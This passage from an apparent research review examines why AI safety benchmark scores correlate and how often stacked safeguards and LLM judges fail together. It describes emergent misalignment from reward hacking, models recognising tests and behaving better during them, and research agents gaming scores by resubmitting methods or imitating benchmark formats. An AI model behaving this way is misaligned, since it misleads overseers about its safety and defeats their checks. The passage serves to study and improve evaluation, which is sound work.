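Neither experiment shows how much of the correlation among released models comes from training effects like these, since developers do not normally fine-tune their products on sabotaged code. A more realistic trigger is reward hacking, which means getting credit from a scoring rule without doing what the rule was meant to reward. Domingues and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind commercial models. An error in how a developer rewards its models could thus affect several safety scores across its whole range of products.

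### The search for an internal cause

If a single internal feature produces the spread, changing that feature directly should move several scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty by adding a fixed pattern, extracted from the original model, to its internal activations while it wrote.

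Two versions of the method raised the MASK score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its level before the harmful training, and reduced misaligned answers to 24.2% and 20.8%. The same internal direction therefore influences both scores. However, about half of the misaligned answers remained even though the model was more honest than originally, so a loss of honesty cannot be the whole cause of the misalignment.

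In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions. The original model's activations could also predict its scores on individual questions after fine-tuning, so some of the unevenness across questions seems to exist before the harmful training begins. This would fit the idea in the title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), that the fine-tuning draws on a character the model could already imitate.

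Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the data implies, or to the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation is based on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other. The steering result is good evidence that two safety scores can share an internal cause, but it comes from one fine-tuned model and does not identify a general "safety" feature.

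### Whether fixing one failure improves other scores

Training against a failure often raises the score on the benchmark used to measure it but improves little else. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent ways of training small open models to behave better. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each team of agents tried many methods and refined the best ones. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed.

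One team working on prompt injection saw its scores on only one benchmark, where its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, each targeting a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. When Chen and colleagues ran each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks the team had not seen, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

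The gains may have carried over so poorly because Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly increased how often a model refused harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap and the accepted ones only 29%. The rejected methods might well have raised scores on the unseen refusal benchmarks too, by making models stricter overall.

Gains did spread when the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks of the same failure together. The scoring rule used the geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not succeed by raising a single score. For all ten failures in the study, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues chose each unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism in a new setting. For deception, they wanted another test of lying under pressure,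 because a model that lies on instruction may need a different remedy.

Whether fixing one failure also reduces others is less certain. Chen and colleagues warn that it can make others worse, since some methods that make a model more consistent also reinforce its existing faults. They therefore trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. The best method used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. All ten scores came from audits with one tool, Petri, so some of the joint improvement could reflect how that tool scores models.

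The effects of harmful training seem to spread more easily than those of corrective training, but the studies are not closely matched. Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark experiments used models with a few billion parameters, and training models of that size on insecure code had little broad effect either. A fair comparison would train copies of the same models on matched good and bad examples, then run the same tests on all of them.

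Mitigations can also appear to fix misalignment while leaving some of it in place. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three mitigations that developers use in production. All three reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in particular contexts. Scores on ordinary safety tests could all improve after such a mitigation because none of the tests includes those contexts.

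### Better behaviour during tests

A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose the model recognises a share a of the test items. It misbehaves at rate t on those items, and at rate u on all others and in ordinary use. Then

measured misconduct = a × t + (1 − a) × u

Suppose model A misbehaves in 20% of ordinary cases. It recognises 90% of test items as tests and never misbehaves on those, so its measured rate is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. Model B misbehaves in 5% of ordinary cases and recognises no tests, so its measured rate is 5%. A looks safer than B, although it misbehaves four times as often in ordinary use.

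If the same figures hold for tests of deception, sabotage and privacy, all three tests wrongly rank A first. Adding more tests that A recognises equally well would increase the agreement without correcting the ranking. Agreement among test scores is therefore not evidence of how models behave in use unless we know that they behave alike in tests and in use. Rivera and colleagues' statistical checks could also miss a model like A.

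Models show signs of recognising tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in conventional alignment evaluations and in real use, and found that signs of evaluation awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in the evaluations. In tests that simulated ordinary use, all three measures of awareness were within 2.6 times their real-world rates. Awareness does not always affect behaviour, but graders judged that it influenced the model's decisions more often in the alignment evaluations than in the simulations.

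One of these measures counts how often a model mentions that it is being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, apart from a jailbreak evaluation, the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in its developer's safety tests as in normal use. This suggests that the tests look realistic, but the developer acknowledges that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. Chen and colleagues also rejected training methods that increased evaluation awareness, but their check relied on visible signs in the conversation.

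Researchers can look in a model's internal activations for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. The probe's AUC was above 0.7 in all six models, where 0.5 is chance. A probe could succeed because the two kinds of prompt differ in style or subject, even if the model doesn't treat either kind as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, partly addresses this objection. After the researchers rewrote the prompts, the signals were still there, and steering could change them.

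The first study cites evidence that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while the second found that training to follow instructions matters more than size. If size is the main cause, evaluation awareness will be hard to separate from capability, because both would rise together across the models being compared. If instruction training matters more, equally capable models could differ in how much their safety scores overstate how safely they behave, and adjusting for capability would not remove that difference.

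A better experiment would use steering to change whether a single model recognizes tests, and measure many safety scores before and after. This is possible at least in open models. If several scores fell together when the model stopped treating the prompts as tests, that would show that test recognition is a shared cause. Existing measurements show that models can often tell tests from real use, but not how much of the agreement among safety benchmarks comes from this ability.

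### Cheating in evaluations

Models can also distort scores by cheating, which here means getting credit for a task without solving it as intended. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Cheating can push different safety scores in opposite directions. A model that cheats on a test of hacking ability looks more dangerous than its skills justify, while a model that games a test of good behaviour looks safer than it is. If some models cheat more readily than others, safety scores on these two kinds of test could be negatively correlated even if hacking skill and good behaviour were unrelated. Reading the records of what the models did, as well as their final scores, would help separate cheating from skill.

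The people or systems that train a model can cheat as well. Chen and colleagues caught their AI agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 proposed training methods. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of those 10 methods reached the top three in its contest, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents throughout. Outside such an experiment, developers know most published benchmarks in advance, and training on material that resembles them could raise many scores at once while changing the model's behavior elsewhere much less.

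## Why correlated scores are not the same as correlated failures

The correlations discussed so far measure whether models that do well on one test also do well on another. A company that deploys a single model needs to know how likely it is that something harmful that gets past one safeguard will also get past the next. That depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same situations, which a correlation across models does not measure.

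The invented figures below show how much the correlation between scores can differ from the correlation between failures. Eight models each receive the same 100 harmful requests. Each model has an input filter that checks the request and an output filter that checks the answer.

| Model | Missed by input filter | Missed by output filter | Missed by both | Expected misses by both if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
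| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| G | 30 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| H | 40 | 40 | 16 | 16 |

Among models A to D, the miss counts of the two filters have a correlation of zero. But within each of these models, every request that gets past the better filter also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker filter stops nothing that the better one misses. Among models E to H, the miss counts have a correlation of 1, but within each model the filters miss requests independently, and the output filter stops between 60% and 90% of what the input filter lets through.

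This is possible because a score is a total and does not show which requests got through. Correlations at different levels can differ in real data too. In the study of robot health attendants, safety and over-refusal were closely linked within two model families but hardly linked across the whole panel.

### The probability that two tests both miss

Suppose two tests each miss 20% of problems. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. To allow for a relationship, let A be 1 when the first test misses a problem and 0 when it catches it, and let B be the same for the second test. The average of A is the miss rate p. Its variance is p − p², or p × (1 − p), because A² always equals A. The product A × B is 1 only when both tests miss, so the covariance of A and B is

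covariance = P(both miss) − p²

The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, which gives

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the chance that both tests miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. That is three times the figure for independent tests, though the second test still catches 40% of what the first one misses. At r = 1, both tests miss the same 20%, so the second adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that stacking ten safety techniques, a strategy called defence in depth, protects no better than using one if their failures are perfectly correlated.

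Correlation matters most when failures are rare:

| Miss rate of each test | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.1 | Both miss, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.73% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% |

If two tests each miss 1% of problems, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses makes them about eleven times as likely to both miss the same problem as they would be if their misses were independent. A correlation this small is also hard to detect.

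When the miss rates differ, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

When two tests have different miss rates, r cannot reach 1. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, the maximum is about 0.67, which is the value for model B in the table. An r of 0.5 can therefore mean nearly complete overlap for one pair of tests and much less for another.

With three or more tests, even the correct value of r for every pair is not enough to determine how often all the tests miss the same problem. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of problem. Three tests all miss the first kind, and each test also misses one other kind that the other two catch. Each test then misses half the problems, and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as if the tests were independent. But all three together also miss a quarter, when independence would give an eighth.

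### Failures need a shared situation

The r in these formulas applies to two tests or safeguards used in the same situations. A sycophancy test and WMDP's multiple-choice questions have no items in common, so they have no joint failure rate, however closely their scores correlate. The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores across models cannot be used as r either.

Attacking safeguards separately also does not show how often they fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studies seven safeguards around two open models and distinguishes three measurements. In the first, researchers attack two safeguards with prompts tailored to each and check which harmful behaviours get past both. In the second, they give both safeguards the same prompt, which measures joint failure as the formula defines it. In the third, they attack the complete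 stack, which measures what a deployer faces. Results from the first do not bound the other two, because a prompt that gets past one safeguard may be easy for another to stop.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack twice against a model with no safeguards to see how much agreement the attack alone would produce. The two runs succeeded on much the same behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Much of the apparent overlap between safeguards may therefore arise because some harmful behaviours are easier to elicit than others.

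They estimated how the complete stack would perform by combining measurements of each safeguard on its own, and these estimates were too optimistic. Wherever the data were precise enough to judge, the real stack let through more attacks than estimated. It also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most item-level data on joint failure comes from giving two models the same questions. This data is directly relevant to safeguards in which one model checks another, because a checker that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will miss them.

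Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a measure of shared errors has to discount this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ make errors independently, their expected agreement is a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂). Two models with 90% accuracy would therefore be expected to agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their error consistency is 0.5. For equally accurate models, error consistency equals r in the joint-failure formula, so these two would both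 be wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which has the same form but uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer option:

observed agreement = average over questions of the sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

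expected agreement = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right answer. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracies would.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The similarity of the models' mistakes, measured by CAPA, rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend.

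Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Among 71 models on another, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. The regression for the second leaderboard predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions both got wrong.

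These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because almost all models tend to pick certain wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline that estimates each wrong answer's popularity from the other models in their panel of 38. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar. They measured similarity by how much better a program compressed two models' texts together than separately. This measure still predicted shared failures after they adjusted for capability and for similarity of meaning.

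Other studies found shared errors in very different tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), models labeled tweets. Of the tweets that at least one of two chatbot-type models got wrong, both got 52% wrong on average, compared with about 13% if their errors were unrelated. The overlap between chatbot-type models and RoBERTa, an older type of model, was only 24%. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' errors in rough numerical estimation correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 by robust measures, and models of the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

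It is less certain that the newest models share more errors as they become more capable. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models commonsense questions with a hidden catch, such as a missing prerequisite. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the two models it rates highest for fidelity, a Claude and a Gemini model, compared with an average of 0.90 within a group of others. Both studies are small, with 12 models in one and 62 tasks in the other, so they do not overturn the trend that Goel, Kim and their colleagues found in much larger panels, but they do suggest that the trend depends on the task.

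### Safeguards that miss the same actions

There is less evidence on safety judgments themselves. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action, and the others were LLM judges. The tests included 560 actions that the safeguards were supposed to block.

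| Pair of safeguards | Miss rate of each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' misses. Using judges from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between misses. A DeepSeek judge's misses correlated with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as strongly as the Anthropic judges' misses did with each other.

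The rules and the judges appear to fail independently here, but Yang's formal tests could not confirm this. Their failures overlapped much more on another team's set of risky code, which every safeguard handled badly. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a subject they did not cover, so a safeguard can fail independently and still be poor. No attacker adapted to the safeguards in this study, and the rules come from Yang's own software.

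A safeguard's individual score did not predict how much it added to the stack. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. The stack of three judges and the rules caught no more actions than before, because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules caught.

Larger panels of judges have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one.

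### Difficulty as a cause of joint failure

Two safeguards can fail together without any shared flaw, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are easy and half are hard. Each of two safeguards misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, for an overall miss rate of 20%. Within each half, their misses are unrelated. Both then miss (0.02² + 0.38²) / 2, or 7.2% of all actions, compared with 4% for fully independent safeguards. In general,

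P(both miss) = p² + variance of the miss rate between situations

Eckhardt and Lee showed this for software in 1985. If the two safeguards find different cases hard, the covariance of their miss rates replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative, and then the safeguards fail together less often than independent ones would. That is a strong argument for combining safeguards that work in different ways.

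Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap difficulty explains, partly because they measure difficulty differently. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, adjusting for how readily the unprotected model produced each harmful behaviour removed 71% of the association among pairs that did not include a separate guard model. Yang's estimates for LLM judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other safeguards Yang used to measure difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and attributed only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to it. However, the items people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for language models.

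Why judges fail together matters for choosing a remedy, even though it doesn't change the deployer's joint failure rate. Replacing one judge with another does little to lower that rate if the same actions are hard for both to judge.

### Common causes in nuclear plants and software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A reactor may have two backup pumps in case one fails, but a flood can disable both. Such events are common-cause failures. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the nuclear industry's guidance on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study.

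The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which assigns a share β of each component's failures to a common cause and treats the rest as independent. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group at once. For two components that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and β is 0.1, both fail about 0.11% of the time. This is close to the earlier result for a 1% miss rate and r = 0.1, because β and r are nearly equal when failures are rare. For Yang's two LLM judges, a β of about 0.46 would reproduce the measured 5.2%. The software that PTC describes leaves out the second term, which is the chance that separate failures happen at the same time.

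Software engineers hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million tests. The versions were individually very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts. The original experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

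When some proponents of the method objected, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether failures are statistically independent. Their result means that nobody should calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates. Extra versions may still help, just as a second judge may still help despite Yang's result.

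### What a risk modeller can use

For a model drawn at random from a panel, the probability that two safeguards both miss has three parts:

P(both miss) = average p₁ × average p₂ + covariance of p₁ and p₂ across models + average covariance within models

For models E to H in the first table, the three parts are 6.25%, 1.25% and 0, for a total of 7.5%. For models A to D, they are 2.25%, 0 and 10.25%, for a total of 12.5%. A correlation across models provides information only about the second part, and calculating that part also requires knowing how widely the miss rates vary. Once a developer has measured both miss rates for its own model, the second part no longer applies. The developer still needs to measure the covariance within that model, which the correlation across models does not provide.

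A correlation across models can still suggest a possible shared cause. For example, the adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance suggests that one tendency to comply with harmful requests affects both text and actions. A modeller could check this by giving one model each harmful request in two forms, as a request for text and as a request for action, and counting how often it complies with both. Shared training might also cause a model and its developer's filters to miss the same dangerous requests, such as those written in dry technical language.

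To estimate how likely safeguards are to fail together, a developer needs the result of every safeguard on every item in a shared set, preferably one that resembles real use. The results should include requests that one safeguard would normally stop before they reached the next. The developer also has to specify what counts as a miss. When Yang stopped counting requests for human review as catches, one judge's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%.

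Two pre-release tests fail together when a model has a flaw that neither detects. Measuring how often this happens requires models with known flaws, such as ones that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If each test misses the flaw in 20 of 100 such models, including 12 that both miss, the joint failure rate is 12%. This figure could be too low, because the flaws that researchers know how to plant may be easier to detect than those that arise by accident.

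Very low joint failure rates are hard to confirm by counting. If no joint miss occurs in n independent situations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Two independent tests with 1% miss rates would have a joint miss rate of 0.01%, and confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 situations without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software with extremely low failure rates, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

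Counting failures on a fixed set of requests is also a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker, who looks for the few inputs that get past every safeguard. The relevant measure of that risk is how often skilled attackers defeat all the safeguards combined.

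## How much evidence a stack of safety evaluations adds

A high correlation between two safety tests across models can be a sign that both tests work or that one of them is redundant. Two good tests should mostly pass the same models, because a safe model should do well on both. But two tests with a shared flaw, such as a judge that scores politeness as safety, will also mostly pass the same models, and then the second test adds little evidence to the first.

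Telling these apart requires looking at safe and unsafe models separately. Equally safe models don't differ in safety, so any correlation among their test results comes from something else the tests share. If the results are uncorrelated within both groups, the tests are conditionally independent.

### The same correlation with and without evidence

Suppose half the models in a panel are safe, and each of two tests passes 90% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones. If the tests make unrelated errors, 81% of the safe models and 9% of the unsafe ones pass both, which is 45% of the panel. Each test passes 60% of the panel, so if the results were unrelated, only 36% would pass both. The correlation between the results is (0.45 − 0.36) / (0.6 × 0.4), or 0.375, and all of it comes from real differences in safety.

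Now take two tests that each pass 60% of the safe models and 60% of the unsafe ones, so neither measures safety. They share a judge whose quirks make their results correlate at 0.375 within each group. Each test again passes 60% of the panel, and 45% of the models pass both. These results are the same as for the two good tests, but here passing both is no evidence that a model is safe.

Researchers cannot distinguish the two pairs by analyzing these pass and fail results alone. They need some other way to know which models are unsafe, such as planting the flaws themselves.

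### What a second pass is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change someone's opinion:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the model is safe) / P(result if the model is unsafe)

odds of safety after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing a good test and an unsafe model has a 30% chance, one pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. That raises even odds that the model is safe to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

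If two tests are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply, so passing both raises the odds of safety ninefold. If their results correlate at 0.6 among safe models and among unsafe models, passing both raises the odds only fourfold. The formula for joint failures also gives the chance of passing both tests, which is 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.864 for a safe model and 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216 for an unsafe one, a ratio of 4. The table gives the probability of safety after each possible outcome, starting from even odds.

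| Outcome | Unrelated errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90% | 80% |
| One passes, one fails | 30% | 30% |
| Both fail | 2% | 9% |

With correlated errors, the second pass raises the probability that the model is safe by 5 percentage points instead of 15. A disagreement between the tests is equally strong evidence with or without correlated errors, because correlation makes disagreements rarer by the same factor for safe and unsafe models.

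Across the whole panel, the correlated tests have a correlation of 0.75. Half of that correlation comes from real differences in safety and half from errors the tests share, but the correlation alone does not show this split.

Nearly all the evidence lost to correlated errors is lost through correlation among unsafe models. If errors correlate at 0.6 only among unsafe models, two passes multiply the odds that a model is safe by 3.75. If they correlate at 0.6 only among safe models, two passes multiply the odds by 9.6, slightly more than if the errors were unrelated. An evaluator therefore mainly needs to know how often unsafe models that pass one test also pass the other. A panel of released models gives little information about this, since few of them are known to be unsafe.

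### A ceiling on long stacks

Even a modest correlation between test results among unsafe models can limit how much evidence a long stack of tests provides. Suppose that one unsafe model in ten recognises tests and passes all of them. The other unsafe models pass each test 22% of the time, which keeps the overall rate for unsafe models at 30%. Safe models still pass each test 90% of the time, and all other errors are unrelated.

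| Tests passed, with no failures | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Odds multiplied by, with test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 243 | 5.9 |

The correlation between any two tests is only about 0.26 among the unsafe models and zero among the safe ones. But after five passes, someone who assumed the tests were independent would put the probability of safety at 99.6%, when it is about 85%. The evidence for safety weakens slightly after the third test because safe models sometimes fail by accident, which makes a long perfect record increasingly typical of models that recognise tests.

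Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive a similar limit for AI auditors that share components, such as the underlying model, with the system they audit. If a shared component makes the system and all its auditors miss a fault for the same reason, adding more auditors with that component cannot help, but a single auditor without it might catch the fault.

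### Four ways to count tests

Several formulas summarise a stack of evaluations as an equivalent number of independent tests, but they measure different things.

One is the survey-sampling formula that earlier reduced 40 related models to about 13 independent ones. For k tests that all correlate with each other at r,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If k tests all correlate with one another at r, their average varies as little as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) uncorrelated tests. Eight tests correlated at 0.5 therefore count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8, uncorrelated tests. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r, so when r is 0.5, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, no number of auditors can count as more than two uncorrelated ones. Kohli's nine LLM judges, whose errors correlated at 0.39, count as about 2.2.

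Another count uses principal components. The amount of variation that a component accounts for is its eigenvalue, and for eight standardised tests the eigenvalues add up to 8. If the tests all correlate at 0.5, the first component has an eigenvalue of 4.5 and the other seven have 0.5 each. The count is

eigenvalue ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

The ratio here is 64/22, or about 2.9. It measures how widely the scores spread over separate dimensions, from 1 if a single component accounts for everything to 8 if all eight matter equally. When the correlations are all equal, the ratio matches the survey formula with r² in place of r, so it gives a larger number.

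Factor analysis gives a count of 1 for these tests, because one hidden variable can account for all their correlations. It ignores whatever is particular to each test, which may be noise but could also be the only measurement anyone has of some rare danger. Rivera and colleagues needed two or three factors for the eight real benchmarks they analysed.

None of these counts depends on whether the tests measure safety. Adding a ninth test that gives every model a random score would show why this matters.

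| Measure | What it answers | Eight tests | With the random test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey formula, using the average correlation | How many unrelated tests would give an equally stable average? | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Eigenvalue ratio | Over how many dimensions do the scores spread? | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Number of factors | How many hidden variables explain the correlations? | 1 | 1 |
| Variation explained in an outside outcome | How well do the tests predict something that matters? | 44% | 44% |

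Two of the counts rise even though the new test is worthless. The last row assumes that each of the eight tests correlates at 0.5 with some outcome outside the stack, such as the rate of harmful incidents after release. One test then accounts for 0.5², or 25%, of the variation in that outcome, and all eight together account for 25% × 1.78, or 44%. This measure is the most useful one for a developer, but it requires outcome data, which are scarce, and a test may not predict the outcome for which data are available. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, none of three safety benchmarks detectably predicted success on retail tasks after adjustment for capability.

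The survey formula can also undercount evidence. The two good tests with unrelated errors correlated at 0.375 across the panel, so the formula gives 2/1.375, or about 1.5 tests. But they provide two tests' worth of evidence, since together they multiply the odds by 9. The formula should use the correlation between the tests' errors, but the correlation between models' scores also reflects real differences in safety.

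If the likelihood ratios are known, one can measure the evidence by their logarithms, which add up when the pieces of evidence are independent. If one pass multiplies the odds by 3, and two passes with errors correlated at 0.6 multiply them by 4, the two together are worth log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26 independent passes.

### Two lines of argument for one claim

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other dangerous systems have long combined separate arguments for the same safety claim into a "multi-legged argument". In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) worked out how much confidence a second leg adds.

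In their main example, each leg is a statistical test that depends on an assumption, such as that the test conditions resemble real use. If the assumption holds, passing the test gives 90% confidence in the claim. There is also a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case they cautiously count the claim as false. One leg therefore gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For two legs, let s be the chance that both assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume that two sound legs give no more confidence than one, so

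confidence = 0.9 × (1 − s)

If the assumptions always fail together, s is 0.1 and the second leg adds nothing. If s is 0.05, confidence is 85.5%. If the assumptions are unrelated, s is 0.01, confidence is 89.1%, and the second leg removes nearly all the doubt about the assumptions.

A second line of evidence can raise confidence more if it is of a different kind from the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood replaced one test with a mathematical proof, whose own assumption also had a 10% chance of being false. Confidence rose to 98.1% when they treated the assumptions as independent. But they think independence is unlikely, because someone who discovers that one assumption is false has reason to suspect that they misunderstood the system in other ways too. They also mention a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light, where more than a century of checks by different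 research teams did not prevent overconfidence in the measurements' accuracy.

### When a second argument lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed how a test and a proof can be combined to support the claim that a safety system will fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers run the system thousands of times without seeing a failure, and they prove that the program meets its written specification. The proof is misleading if the specification is wrong, and the test is misleading if the checker used to decide whether outputs are correct is faulty. One misunderstanding about what the system has to do could cause both errors.

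The result depends on how likely an expert thinks each error is and how closely the two are linked. These are the confidence levels in three of their examples:

| Example | Testing only | Verification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leg helps | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| Testing adds almost nothing to verification | 70.76% | 67.02% | 67.03% |
| Verification undermines testing | 99.96% | 96.6% | 96.7% |

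In the first example, doubt falls from 12% to 4.5%. Someone who simply multiplied the two doubts would have put it at 1.4%.

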